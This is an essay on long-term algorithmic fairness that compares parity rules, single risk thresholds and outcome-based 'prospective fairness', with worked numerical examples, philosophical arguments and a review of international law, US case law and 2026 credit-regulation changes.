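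Parity also doesn't raise the total score in this model. The scores of all 300 people sum to 500 in both long-run states, because both have the same number of acceptances, 50. Moving from the unequal state to the equal one raises the protected group's average score from 0 to 1.67 and lowers the others' from 2.5 to 1.67. The institution also loses, because the average score of the people it accepts falls from 6.0 to about 4.7. That loss doesn't count as inaccuracy, because the model defines success by rank.

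Withdrawing the parity rule can also undo its effect. Equal means of 5/3 are an equilibrium even without parity, but Paaßen and colleagues show that this equilibrium is unstable if there are places for fewer than 1/e (about 37%) of the applicants. In the example there are places for 17%, and a small gap grows by about 40% a round. If the institution dropped parity at a gap of 0.01, the gap would return to 0.5 in about a dozen rounds. With 150 places instead of 50, small gaps would shrink by themselves. So where places are scarce, as in the case the paper is about, the institution has to keep parity permanently, although the rule does no harm while the groups are equal.

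Mouzannar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about parity with a much more general response rule. They assume only that people respond to the acceptance rates in their own group, and that someone already qualified is at least as likely to be qualified in the next round as someone who isn't. If the institution achieves parity by rejecting qualified people from the advantaged group, the two groups become equally qualified from almost any starting point, but the institution does no better than it would have without parity, and may do worse. If it achieves parity by accepting unqualified people from the disadvantaged group, the groups may never become equally qualified. When they do, they are at least as qualified as they would have been without parity.

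### Parity at the entrance to the labour market

Hu and Chen (2017) set out to design something more ambitious in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, a parity rule that a government could later drop. Liu and colleagues compare their proposal to an economic argument for affirmative action that Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra made in 1992.

Hu and Chen begin by objecting to judging applicants only by their training, because training is a choice and has a higher cost for some people than for others. Hiring everyone above the same level of training treats similar applicants alike but does not account for this difference. In their model, ability has the same distribution in both groups, but the cost of training depends on both a person's ability and the group's reputation, which is the share of its members who have recently done well in skilled jobs. The cost is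 higher for a member of the group with the worse reputation than for an equally able member of the other group. Hu and Chen base this assumption on research on segregated neighbourhoods and unequal access to resources. Fewer people in the group with the worse reputation then train and fewer do well, so the next generation faces the same high cost.

Workers pass through two markets. In the temporary market, firms must hire the same share of each group, and they pick the best-trained workers from each. Because training costs more in group B, firms have to set a lower training threshold for that group to hire the required share. Workers either train just enough to meet their group's threshold or don't train at all, and those who miss it can never compete for a skilled job. Training makes a worker more likely to be qualified but doesn't guarantee it. Once hired, a worker chooses between high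 and low effort. High effort makes a good result more likely, and it is easier for qualified workers.

After a random time, the worker moves to the permanent market, where parity no longer applies. Firms there look only at a worker's record, the share of past jobs that went well. They keep hiring workers whose record is close to what constant high effort would produce. They allow for some bad luck, but less as the record gets longer. In the model, these firms have no reason to consider group membership.

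Hu and Chen prove that under these rules the two groups end up with the same reputation. The parity rule ensures that firms hire the same proportion of each group and choose its most able members, so the workers hired from the two groups differ only in how many of them are qualified. Their results on the job differ by less. Suppose that 70% of the workers hired from group A and 40% of those from group B are qualified, and that qualified workers get good results in 78% of jobs and unqualified workers in 54%. Group A then gets good results in 71% of jobs and group B in 64%. The 30-point gap in qualification leads to a 7-point gap in results, and the results determine what training will cost the next generation.

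As the two groups' reputations converge, their training costs and hiring bars converge too. Once the reputations are equal, a firm that took the best-trained applicants would hire the same share of each group even without the rule. The rule then no longer affects anyone's decision, so the government can remove it.

### What the proof needs

The proof assumes that both groups have equal ability and that parity holds at the only entrance to skilled work. It also requires that reputation not affect the next generation's qualification too strongly. In the example, the gap closes only if the 7-point difference in results produces a gap of less than 30 points in the next generation's qualification. If reputation affected training costs so strongly that each point of difference in results became five points of difference in qualification, the gap would grow to 36 points. Hu and Chen assume this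 effect never enlarges a gap, but they specify only that a better reputation means more qualified workers, and set no limit on the effect's strength.

The claim that the government can drop the rule also goes slightly beyond what they prove. Their theorem shows that the equal state is stable while parity is in force. They argue that when firms use a single bar for everyone, differences in reputation need not shrink, because fewer people from the group with the worse reputation get through the entrance. If the groups are exactly equal when the rule ends, the single bar keeps them equal. Whether the groups would return to equality after a later shock to one group's reputation depends on the strength of the same link.

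A second theorem, on welfare, holds that if firms want more skilled workers than they can find and the wage is already at its maximum, the equal state leaves some people better off than hiring without parity and nobody worse off. A single hiring standard excludes able members of group B who would have succeeded in the permanent market. The members of group A hired in their place aren't able enough to be hired there later, so Hu and Chen conclude that they lose nothing when parity excludes them. That overlooks the wage they would have earned in the temporary market. If demand is limited, the theorem doesn't apply, and some of group B's gains may come from losses to group A.

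Hu and Chen acknowledge that hiring during the transition to equality may not satisfy any group or individual notion of fairness. They accept this because they see rewards for merit in the labour market mainly as a way to get people to invest and make an effort, rather than as prizes that people deserve. They also say that interventions other than parity could work, such as subsidies for childhood education in poor areas.

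### Stereotypes that confirm themselves

The main objection to parity as a temporary measure predates all of these models. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, asked whether minority workers would keep the gains from affirmative action after it ended. Employers in their model assign each worker to an ordinary job or a better one. They profit from promoting a qualified worker and lose from promoting an unqualified one, but they see only a worker's group and an imperfect test result. Workers decide beforehand whether to invest in becoming qualified, and the cost of doing so has the same distribution in both groups.

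A numerical example based on one in the paper shows how two identical groups can end up with different qualification rates. Workers' costs of becoming qualified are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and promotion is worth 0.7 to each worker. Of the qualified workers, 70% pass the test and 30% get an unclear result. Of the unqualified, 80% fail and 20% get an unclear result. An employer gains 2 from promoting a qualified worker and loses 3 from promoting an unqualified one. Promoting someone with an unclear result is therefore worthwhile for the employer only if at least half of that person's group is qualified.

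Suppose employers believe that 56% of group A and 49% of group B are qualified, and they promote people with unclear results only if they belong to group A. Becoming qualified then raises a group A member's chance of promotion from 20% to 100%. If a promotion is worth 0.7, that increase is worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the 56% of the group whose cost is below 0.56 invest. In group B, becoming qualified raises the chance from 0 to 70%, which is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so 49% invest.

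Both beliefs turn out to be correct, although the only difference between the groups is what employers expect of them. Employers promote 65% of group A and 34% of group B. No single employer can end this by being more generous, because workers invest before they know which employer they will meet.

Coate and Loury note that requiring the same standard for both groups would solve the problem, since everyone would have the same reason to invest. They set this rule aside because a regulator can see whom an employer promoted but not everything the employer knew. They think a government can enforce a quota instead, which they model as demographic parity in promotions. Their objection to the equal-standard rule is weaker for an automated classifier than for human judgement, because a regulator could in principle inspect the classifier's inputs and cut-offs.

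### How a quota can weaken the reason to invest

Now suppose the government requires equal promotion rates, and that group A makes up 95% of the workforce. Employers have to raise group B's rate from 34% to 65% or lower group A's. Promoting everyone in group B with an unclear result brings the group to 59%. To close the remaining gap, they can promote some members of group B who failed the test or refuse some members of group A with unclear results. Among 1,000 workers, raising group B's rate by one point by promoting people who failed means half a bad promotion on average, a loss of 1.5. Lowering group A's rate by one point means refusing 9.5 people who were worth promoting, a loss of about 2.7. The employers therefore promote about 14% of the members of group B who fail.

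This lowers the reward for becoming qualified in group B. An unqualified member now has a 31% chance of promotion, so becoming qualified adds 69 percentage points, slightly less than the 70 it added before the quota. The share who invest therefore drops from 49% to 48%. Employers then find fewer qualified people in group B and have to promote more who fail, which lowers the reward again. The process settles when 44% of group B is qualified and employers promote 21% of those who fail.

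Coate and Loury call this outcome a patronising equilibrium. Group B gets promotions at the same rate as group A, but the quota has lowered employers' opinion of group B, and that opinion is still accurate. If the government lifted the quota, employers would stop promoting members of group B whose results are unclear, because fewer than half the group would be qualified. Its promotion rate would fall from 65% to 31%, then recover only to the original 34%, so the quota has to be permanent to protect the gains.

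Under the quota, this example has another equilibrium, in which 56% of each group is qualified and everyone is treated equally. But it is unstable, because even if 55% of group B were qualified, employers would have to promote a few people who failed, and the qualified share of group B would start to fall.

In the example, the patronising outcome requires group A to make up more than about 91% of the workforce. If each group made up half, employers would lose much less by refusing members of group A with unclear results than by promoting members of group B who failed. They would therefore promote everyone in group B with an unclear result but nobody in the group who failed. After one round, 56% of group B and 54% of group A would invest, and the stereotype would have almost no basis.

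Coate and Loury also prove that patronising equilibria can arise with smooth distributions of test results and costs, so they don't depend on the three-result test. They also identify conditions under which a quota must succeed. A lower standard always lets more people through directly, but it may also reduce the number who become qualified. If the direct effect is always larger, two groups with the same promotion rate must face the same standard, so they must be equally qualified. Roughly, this holds if the test gives little information about who invested, or if the investment isn't worthwhile for the average worker even when its reward is greatest. However, a quota can also make the groups equal by lowering employers' opinion of group A, which may leave both groups worse off.

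The same logic applies when the groups really do differ at the start. Suppose worse schooling makes it harder for group B to invest in qualifications, and standards are already so low that lowering them further discourages such investment. A modest quota then gives group B more of the good jobs but widens the gap in qualification.

Coate and Loury would rather pay disadvantaged workers a bonus for winning a promotion. At any given standard, the bonus makes qualification more valuable, whereas a subsidy to employers, like a quota, can lead them to lower the standard too far. Once a large enough bonus has broken the stereotype, the government can phase the bonus out. They make an exception for cases where employers promote nobody from group B. No bonus then gives the group's members a reason to invest, and affirmative action seems to be the only way to make progress, which supports the other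 side. The protected group in Paaßen and colleagues' example ends up in much the same position. After California's voters banned affirmative action in the state, Loury argued that some form of it was still necessary, and favoured a "developmental" kind that concentrates on building skills.

### How far a temporary rule answers the objection

Hu and Chen cite Coate and Loury's self-confirming stereotypes as one reason to intervene, and their own design avoids the patronising equilibrium, mainly because firms can see how much training each applicant has. In Coate and Loury's model the investment is hidden, so an employer who has to fill a quota ends up promoting people who never invested. In Hu and Chen's model firms set a lower standard for group B, but applicants still have to meet it and no one without training is hired, so members of group B can't rely on the quota in place of training.

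Because nobody trains beyond what the bar demands, the lower bar still leaves workers hired from group B less likely to be qualified than those from group A, as in the example with 40% and 70%. Parity removes this difference only indirectly, as group B's improving reputation makes training cheaper and lets firms raise the bar. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, the cost of becoming qualified stays the same however many members of the group succeed, so a quota can help only by changing the standard that workers face.

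Requiring parity only at entry also limits the harm it can do to incentives. A worker who got in under the lower bar has to perform to stay in skilled work, since firms in the permanent market look at individual records. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, promotion is the whole reward and a worker promoted by mistake keeps it, so the quota weakens the only incentive to qualify. Hu and Chen's workers consider the later market when they choose how much effort to make on the job, but not when they choose their training, because the model has them weigh the cost of training only against the current skilled wage.

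The design thus answers the objection for jobs where employers can verify training and where one generation's success makes training cheaper for the next. An entry-level post that requires a recognised certificate nearly meets the first condition. The design is a poor answer where the relevant investment is the kind Coate and Loury had in mind, such as effort at school or good work habits. An employer has to infer these from a noisy signal, so a parity rule at the entrance could produce patronising hiring before any worker has a record, a case Hu and Chen's theorem doesn't cover.

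## The case for fairness in each decision, whatever follows

Feedback control and temporary parity both give some people a worse decision today so that the groups will be more equal later. Feedback control sets a higher bar for the less qualified group. In the first round of Raab and Liu's main simulation, about 18 of every 1,000 qualified members of group B are refused a loan that they would have got under the single cut-off. Hu and Chen's parity rule makes firms pass over better-trained members of group A. On a procedural view of fairness, an institution may not do this, because it owes a fair decision to the person it is judging now, even if an unfair one would benefit somebody else later.

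The view draws on an old objection to adding up gains and losses across people. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1971) argued that utilitarianism treats a society like one person, who can sensibly accept pain now for a larger benefit later. A borrower refused a loan at 30 so that strangers will be better qualified in 26 years gets no such benefit. She also can't avoid the refusal by changing her conduct, because the bank would have accepted her with the same record if she belonged to the other group.

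Her loss is certain, while the benefit depends on a forecast. In Raab and Liu's model, a correction that closes the gap between groups under one set of payoffs widens it under another. A bank that misjudges how people respond will have treated her unfairly and also made the groups less equal.

Governments routinely place burdens on people today for the sake of people later, for example when they tax workers to build a railway, so the procedural view can't rest on the burden alone. The *Algorithmic Fairness* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers both comparative complaints, about being treated worse than someone else, and non-comparative ones. The refused borrower's complaint is comparative, because an equally good applicant got the loan by belonging to a different group. If the bank instead raised its lending standard for everybody to build up its reserves, she might still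 be refused, but she wouldn't have that complaint.

### One standard of risk for everybody

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, made this idea precise. An institution should estimate each person's risk as accurately as it can, then choose an acceptable level of risk and apply the same limit to everyone. A lender would refuse an applicant with features x when the probability of default, r(x), reaches that limit, t. They argue that such a rule fits widely accepted legal standards and, with a suitable limit, maximises a natural measure of welfare for all groups.

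The rule can produce different error rates in different groups. Suppose most good borrowers in one group are obviously safe, while most in another are close to the limit. An accurate lender will refuse a larger share of good borrowers from the second group, even though it applies the same limit to both. To equalise the error rates, it would have to refuse some people in one group who are safer than people it accepts in the other. Corbett-Davies and Goel regard that as unfair to the individuals and potentially harmful to both groups.

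Their rule lets the institution consider group membership. Women tend to go on to commit fewer violent crimes than men with comparable records, so a risk score that leaves out sex overstates women's risk. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use sex-specific tools for this reason. Sex affects the risk estimate in these tools, but the acceptable level of risk can still be the same for everyone. A group-specific cut-off of the kind Raab and Liu propose instead changes the acceptable level.

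But a single limit isn't enough to make decisions fair. A bank that wanted to exclude minority applicants could estimate risk from their neighbourhoods alone and ignore their incomes and credit histories. Even if its estimates were right on average for every neighbourhood, it would still refuse creditworthy people who live in risky ones. The data can also be misleading. Police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor drug offences, so a model that predicts arrests will overstate the risk that black people reoffend. The procedural view is therefore demanding, because an institution has to find and use the information that separates one applicant from another.

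Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument makes a single limit for all groups the default and requires anyone who departs from it to justify doing so, but it doesn't rule out a departure. They write that a single limit can fail where "externalities and equilibrium effects" outweigh the immediate harms and benefits of decisions, which is the situation in dispute here. They mention lending, where different limits for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

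### Like treatment without equal acceptance

The term "present-period fairness" often covers both the claim that an institution must treat like cases alike and the claim that it must accept equal shares of each group. Raab and Liu's category of normative present fairness includes both, but they frequently conflict. In the example where 60% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, the perfect classifier treats like cases alike but fails demographic parity. Accepting 60 people from each group achieves parity, but only by favouring unqualified people from group B over unqualified people from group A.

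Demographic parity did worst in Raab and Liu's main simulation, but that result does not count against the procedural view, which asks only for like treatment. Hu and Chen, who favour parity, defend it as a means to an end and concede that it may be unfair in the meantime. The finding that equalised odds and the single cut-off keep the qualification gap open does challenge the procedural view.

Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued against the idea that fairness requires equal rates of any kind. In his example, each person gets a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is then sent at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts heads if the chance on the label is above one half. It has no information about the rooms, uses the only relevant fact, and can't be improved. In the numbers below, the coins land heads exactly as often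 as their labels predict.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People for whom the algorithm predicts heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Correct predictions among those who get heads | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Wrong predictions among those who get tails | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

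The algorithm fails demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, even though half the people in each room get heads. Hedden shows that it fails ten of the eleven statistical conditions he lists from the literature. It satisfies only calibration within groups, which requires, for example, that 75% of the people given a score of 75% get heads in each room. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for a prediction to be fair.

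Suppose a prediction of heads wins a prize. One way to satisfy equal opportunity would be to withhold the prize from four of the twelve people in room A whose coins have a 75% chance of heads. In each room, six of the ten people who get heads would then win. But all ten people with 60% coins in room B would still get the prize, so equalising the rates would treat those four people in room A worse than people with weaker cases.

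Critics reply that borrowers, unlike coins, don't carry labels. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a paper that Hertweck wrote with three colleagues, which distinguishes predictions based on data about the person alone from predictions based on data about similar people. A coin's label describes that coin, but a credit score describes how other people with similar records behaved, and the applicant may be unlike them. On this argument, a condition that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for credit scores.

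The underlying disagreement is about which people count as alike. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects, regardless of traits like race. If the justifying feature is whether a person would actually repay, this amounts to equalised odds, and a score is unfair to good borrowers in one group if it recognises them less reliably than those in another. If the feature is the risk a lender can know about, the principle supports a single risk limit. Rooms aren't socially important, so the coin algorithm doesn't violate the principle. But if the rooms were races, a person whose coin was going to land heads would have a 90% chance of the prize in one race and 60% in the other, which is much harder to call fair.

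Hedden limits his conclusion to predictions. A decision based on a fair prediction may be unfair, and he allows that institutions might reasonably use different thresholds for different groups. He generally advises using several policies to meet several goals. A city that wants less traffic and less inequality can charge drivers at rush hour and cut income tax for low earners, instead of designing the road charge to achieve both goals. Similarly, a society can keep a fair algorithm unchanged and address inequality through tax or reparations. He acknowledges that such measures may be politically impossible, in which case there may be good reason to modify even a fair algorithm.

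### Equality at a time and equality over a life

A supporter of long-term fairness might say that unfairness during a transition matters less if the transition ends in equality. Philosophers have debated a similar claim about individual lives. In *Equality and Time* (1989), Dennis McKerlie asked whether egalitarians should compare people's whole lives or parts of them. He imagined a society with large inequalities in which people regularly swap places, so that everyone's life goes equally well overall. That society is perfectly equal if only complete lives matter, but McKerlie thought the inequality between people at any given time was still objectionable.

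He also considered comparing people at the same stage of life, such as one person's youth with another's, even if they were young in different decades. Larry Temkin (1993), who examined the same three options in *Inequality*, likewise doubted that egalitarians can judge inequality by complete lives alone.

When we compare complete lives, later gains can make up for a temporary sacrifice only if they go to the person who made it. If each round takes a year, someone denied a business loan at 30 because of feedback control would be 56 by the time the gap had almost closed, and her life as a whole would probably be worse than that of an equally qualified contemporary in group A. Comparing people at the same age shows a further inequality, between her and the members of her own group who turn 30 after the correction has worked.

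Comparing people at each moment can favour feedback control over a single cut-off. If the gap in qualification starts at 30 points and feedback control shrinks it by an eighth each round, the gaps add up to 240 points over all rounds. Under a single cut-off, the gap stays near 30 points, so the total passes 240 after about eight rounds. But the single cut-off does better if one adds up differences in how the bank treats qualified people, because its total is zero, while feedback control starts with a difference of three points. Choosing a time period therefore can't settle the dispute until one has decided what should be equal.

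Waiting also harms people. If the bank keeps its single cut-off and the groups stay isolated from each other, every later generation of group B will have fewer qualified members than it might have had. A defender of the procedural view can answer that the bank treats each of them exactly like an equally qualified member of group A, so their complaint is against whoever maintains the isolation. That answer is weaker for a government than for a single bank, because a government is responsible for more than its lending.

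The conflict is less severe if the institution itself pays for the transition to equal qualification. Coate and Loury's bonus for disadvantaged workers who win a promotion gives them a reason to become qualified without changing anyone's chance of promotion at a given level of evidence. It still treats the groups differently, but nobody loses a job to improve someone else's prospects.

### Legal measures with an end point

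International law allows temporary unequal treatment as a means to equality. Under Article 1(4) of the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination (ICERD), adopted in 1965, special measures taken solely to secure the adequate advancement of groups that need protection do not count as discrimination. The measures must not lead to separate rights for different racial groups, and states must end them after achieving their objectives. Article 4 of the 1979 convention on discrimination against women (CEDAW) has a similar exception for "temporary special measures" to speed up equality between men and women in practice.

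Under both treaties, a measure ends when it achieves its objective, with no set date. This suits a policy like Hu and Chen's, which makes itself unnecessary. It suits Coate and Loury's patronising equilibrium badly, because the quota there holds back the qualification it was supposed to encourage, so the objective is never met. Under feedback control, a lender would struggle to describe a higher bar for the disadvantaged group as a measure for that group's advancement, although that is how the gap closes in Raab and Liu's main simulation.

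The US Supreme Court has been stricter about both the purpose of such policies and when they must end. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), it let the University of Michigan's law school consider race in admissions to gain the educational benefits of a diverse student body. The majority required such policies to be "limited in time" and expected them to be unnecessary in 25 years. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, concurring, linked this time limit to the two treaties.

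Twenty years later, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina, partly because they had no meaningful end point. The universities had proposed to stop when their student bodies were diverse enough without the programmes. The Court replied that measuring this by racial shares would be racial balancing, which it considers unconstitutional, and that periodic review couldn't replace an end point. It also stressed that admissions are zero-sum, so a preference for some applicants necessarily counts against others, which is close to the procedural argument about who is disadvantaged.

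The ruling left room for race-based measures that remedy specific, identified instances of unlawful discrimination. A general wish to make groups equally qualified doesn't meet that test. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor made the long-term argument that "ignoring race will not equalize a society that is racially unequal".

### US credit rules in late 2026

For lenders, the main American statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which since 1976 has prohibited discrimination by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, among other grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) revised the detailed rules in April. Age is the only prohibited characteristic that a statistically sound credit score may use, and it can't count against an elderly applicant. A lender therefore can't set a separate cut-off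 for each race, whichever group would face the higher one. It also can't use sex to improve its risk estimates, although Wisconsin does so in criminal justice and the single-limit argument would recommend it.

The act has an exception that resembles the treaties' special measures. Lenders may run "special purpose credit programs" for people who would otherwise be unable to get credit. For-profit lenders could restrict such a programme to members of one race or sex until this year, when the CFPB forbade them to use race, colour, national origin or sex as a criterion. To use another protected characteristic, such as religion, they must have evidence that each participant would be refused credit because of it. Their written plan must state how long the programme will last or when they will review the need for it. The bureau also withdrew its 2020 advisory on designing these programmes, calling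 the advisory "now outdated", according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

Disparate impact is the doctrine that a neutral rule can be illegal because of its effects. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe the case that established it, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its black employees and had little to do with performance. The Supreme Court found the requirement illegal regardless of the company's intent. The same disparity would have been legal if the diploma had been necessary for the job, so even this doctrine allows unequal acceptance rates when an employer can justify them.

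In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Justice Department and the Energy Department withdrew their guidance on the doctrine in 2025. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding its own provisions. The Education Department followed on 23 July with a rule that took effect immediately and without public comment.

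The new credit regulation states that the act doesn't provide for an "effects test". The CFPB argues that the statute lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other laws. It acknowledges that congressional reports from 1975 and 1976 support the opposite reading, and that the Court has never decided the question. A neutral criterion is still illegal if a lender designs or applies it as a deliberate proxy for a protected characteristic.

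The regulation has been in force since 21 July 2026. Fair-housing groups and two firms sued in May but didn't ask the court to suspend the regulation during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October. Fourteen state attorneys general have declared that they will keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The agencies can't overrule the Supreme Court, which has recognised disparate-impact claims under the employment and housing statutes.

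These changes remove a way of enforcing the procedural view, even though they seem to favour it. Outsiders rarely see why a lender refused someone, so an unexplained difference in refusals between groups may be the first sign that the lender treats like cases differently. Hedden allows for this when he says that failing a statistical condition can be evidence of unfairness without being unfair in itself. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, cites a New York state report which found that lenders refused mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants, even after allowing for credit score, income and loan size. If those factors capture everything relevant to repayment, the refusals break the rule of like treatment, and one can object to them without considering their future effects.

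### Lasting inequality from fair decisions

The main reply to the procedural view is that an institution can decide every case fairly and still leave one group permanently behind. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* shows how this can happen to groups that start identical. Its model has two groups of equal size, and each person is either a "high" type, who is likely to succeed, or a "low" type. A college has places for a fixed share of the population, which is less than half.

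The college sees everyone's type without error. It must never admit a low type while rejecting a high type, must give people of the same type the same chance in both groups, and must fill every place. Only one deterministic rule meets all three requirements. If there are fewer places than high types, the college divides the places between the groups in proportion to their numbers of high types. Otherwise, it admits every high type and divides the remaining places in proportion to the groups' numbers of low types. This rule satisfies equalised odds in every round, so someone who cares only about the decisions has no reason to object to it.

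Each round is a generation. People who attend become or remain high types with probability p. High types who don't get in keep their status with a much smaller probability, and low types who don't get in remain low. If both groups face these same probabilities, they become equal on average. With p at 90% and places for 30% of people, groups that start with 10% and 70% high types both settle at 27% high types.

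The gap between the groups can take a very long time to close. Once there are places for all the high types, a low type in this example has about a 4% chance of getting in. The gap in the next generation is then 0.9 × 0.96, or about 86%, of the present one. A gap of 30 points takes 24 generations to fall below one point, which is 600 years at 25 years per generation. If college made only half its students high types, the gap would close in four generations, so an old injustice lasts longer under a fair admissions rule when a college place is more valuable.

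Chance also keeps creating new gaps between groups, especially where few people compete. In simulations with about ten people in each group and places for a tenth of the population, nearly all the high types belonged to one group when the gap was at its widest in 100 generations. This matters little for university admissions, which have thousands of applicants, but it could matter for promotions in a small department or for a fellowship with few winners.

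A small network effect makes the inequality permanent. Suppose people who don't get into college are slightly more likely to become high types if their group currently has more high types, perhaps because successful members help others find work. The paper calls this extra probability an affinity advantage. Solving its equations with an advantage of three percentage points gives about 35% high types in the leading group and 20% in the other, permanently. At 15 points or more, the other group ends up with no high types and no college places. Luck in an early generation may have decided which group leads.

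A richer simulation, in which ability varies continuously, gave similar results. Each group got about half the places without an affinity advantage. A small advantage gave the leading group about 60% on average, and larger advantages often gave it more than 70%.

A defender of fair decisions can accept all of this and argue that the problem lies outside the college. The admissions rule doesn't create the affinity advantage, and society could offset it by helping people in the trailing group who don't get in. Adding places also helps. If the college has room for 45% of people instead of 30%, the same three-point advantage leaves about 46% high types in one group and 36% in the other. Both shares are higher than before and the gap is a third smaller, while the college still treats every applicant alike.

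By the same equations, a brief departure from like treatment could nearly close the gap between the groups. Suppose each group has 100 people, with 35 high types in the leading group and 20 in the other, and the college gives each group 30 places. In the first generation it has to refuse five high types from the leading group and admit ten low types from the other. By the next generation the groups have about 29 and 27 high types, and the college can admit every high type from then on. Only low types are still treated differently, with about a 1% chance of admission in the leading group and 4% in the other. Anyone who holds that each decision must be fair whatever follows has to side with the five high types refused in the first generation, even though like treatment would leave a gap of 15 points in every later generation.

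## The case for equalising what people end up with

On one view, the distribution of social goods such as jobs, income and housing should be equalised, and predictions and qualifications matter only for their effect on it. Few people want to be creditworthy for its own sake. They want the house or the business that a loan pays for. Qualification is more central for Raab and Liu, who want groups to become equally qualified, and on the procedural view, where institutions should treat equally good applicants alike.

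Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, object that the leading definitions of fairness legitimise any inequality that "merit" justifies, where merit is roughly what the decision-maker gains by choosing a person. Suppose a lender has 90 loans for 200 applicants, 100 each from group A, which is 60% qualified, and group B, which is 30% qualified. If the lender can't tell good borrowers from bad and draws lots, about 45% of each group get a loan. If it then learns to recognise good borrowers perfectly, 60% of group A and 30% of group B get one. The lender satisfies equalised odds in both cases, although a 30-point gap in loan rates has opened. Kasy and Abebe would ask instead how an algorithm changes inequality, including inequality within groups, and who has power over the algorithm. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the fairness textbook, argues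 in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that an algorithm's statistics usually have "at best a nebulous relationship" to what happens to people.

### Comparing the world before and after

Zezulka and Genin (2024) turned this view into a method in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*. They call the usual fairness conditions retrospective because researchers check them on the training data, before anyone has used the classifier. Their alternative, "prospective fairness", requires an institution to choose a measure of inequality that matters in its setting, and to compare the level of inequality before the classifier is in use with the level it can expect afterwards. They don't claim that there is one correct measure.

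One example is a score that predicts who will stay unemployed for a year or more. The employment service in Flanders uses such a score to contact the people at highest risk first. Austria's employment service planned to concentrate its support on people with middling prospects and offer little to those with very good or very bad ones. A high score therefore makes a person more likely to get help in Flanders but less likely under the Austrian plan, so nobody can judge the score without knowing its use. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (Zezulka and Genin, 2023) points to a variable in the Austrian proposal called "obligation to care", which lowers the predicted chance of finding work and can apply only to women. This variable would move a mother up the list in Flanders, but in Austria it could push her into the group that gets little support.

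Retrospective conditions also tend to stop holding once a score is used. Zezulka and Genin cite a proof by Alan Mishler and Niccolò Dalmasso that a score which satisfies equalised odds in training will violate it once officials act on the score, because their actions change who gets help and therefore who stays unemployed.

To forecast the later distribution, Zezulka and Genin add up, over every kind of person x and every programme d,

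risk of x in d (old data) × share of x in the group (old data) × chance that the new policy sends x to d.

Suppose half of the women in a district have little work experience. Their risk of long-term unemployment is 60% without training and 50% with it. For the other half, the risks are 30% and 25%. If caseworkers train a fifth of each half, the women's overall rate of long-term unemployment is 43.5%. If a new policy gives all the places to the inexperienced half, two-fifths of them get training and the overall rate falls to 43%. The policy changes only the women's chances of getting a place, which the service knows in advance because it sets them.

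Five assumptions justify taking the rest from old records. The mildest is that a person's recorded outcome is the one their programme produces for them. The strongest is that the records include everything that influenced both the caseworker's choice and the person's prospects. If caseworkers sent the most motivated people to computer courses and didn't record motivation, the courses would look better than they are. Another assumption is that the new policy never sends people to a programme that nobody like them has attended, since there would be no records of how such people fared in it.

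The programmes must stay as effective as before for each kind of person. This assumption fails if a course works by moving its graduates ahead of other applicants for the same jobs. Finally, the mix of people who become unemployed must stay the same. Zezulka and Genin admit that this is strictly false, because some of the people the programmes help will later lose their jobs again, with different records. They hope the effect is small, since far more people are employed than unemployed.

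### Six programmes for the Swiss unemployed

They applied the method to Swiss records of people aged 24 to 55 who registered as unemployed in 2003. After restricting the data to the German-speaking cantons, they had 64,296 people, and they report results for a test set of half of them, 32,148. In that set 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed, a gap of 3.9 percentage points. ("Long-term" here describes the unemployment. The study follows a single round of decisions, so it isn't about long-term fairness in Raab and Liu's sense.)

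The Swiss service offered six programmes, and most people got none. Zezulka and Genin estimated that computer courses lowered the risk of long-term unemployment by 11.4 percentage points on average, vocational training by 11.1, language courses by 5.3 and personality training by 1.8. Job-search programmes raised the risk by 3.4 points and employment programmes by 1.8. The number of places on each programme had little to do with how well it worked. In the test set, 5,868 people had attended a job-search programme, compared with 869 for computer and vocational courses combined.

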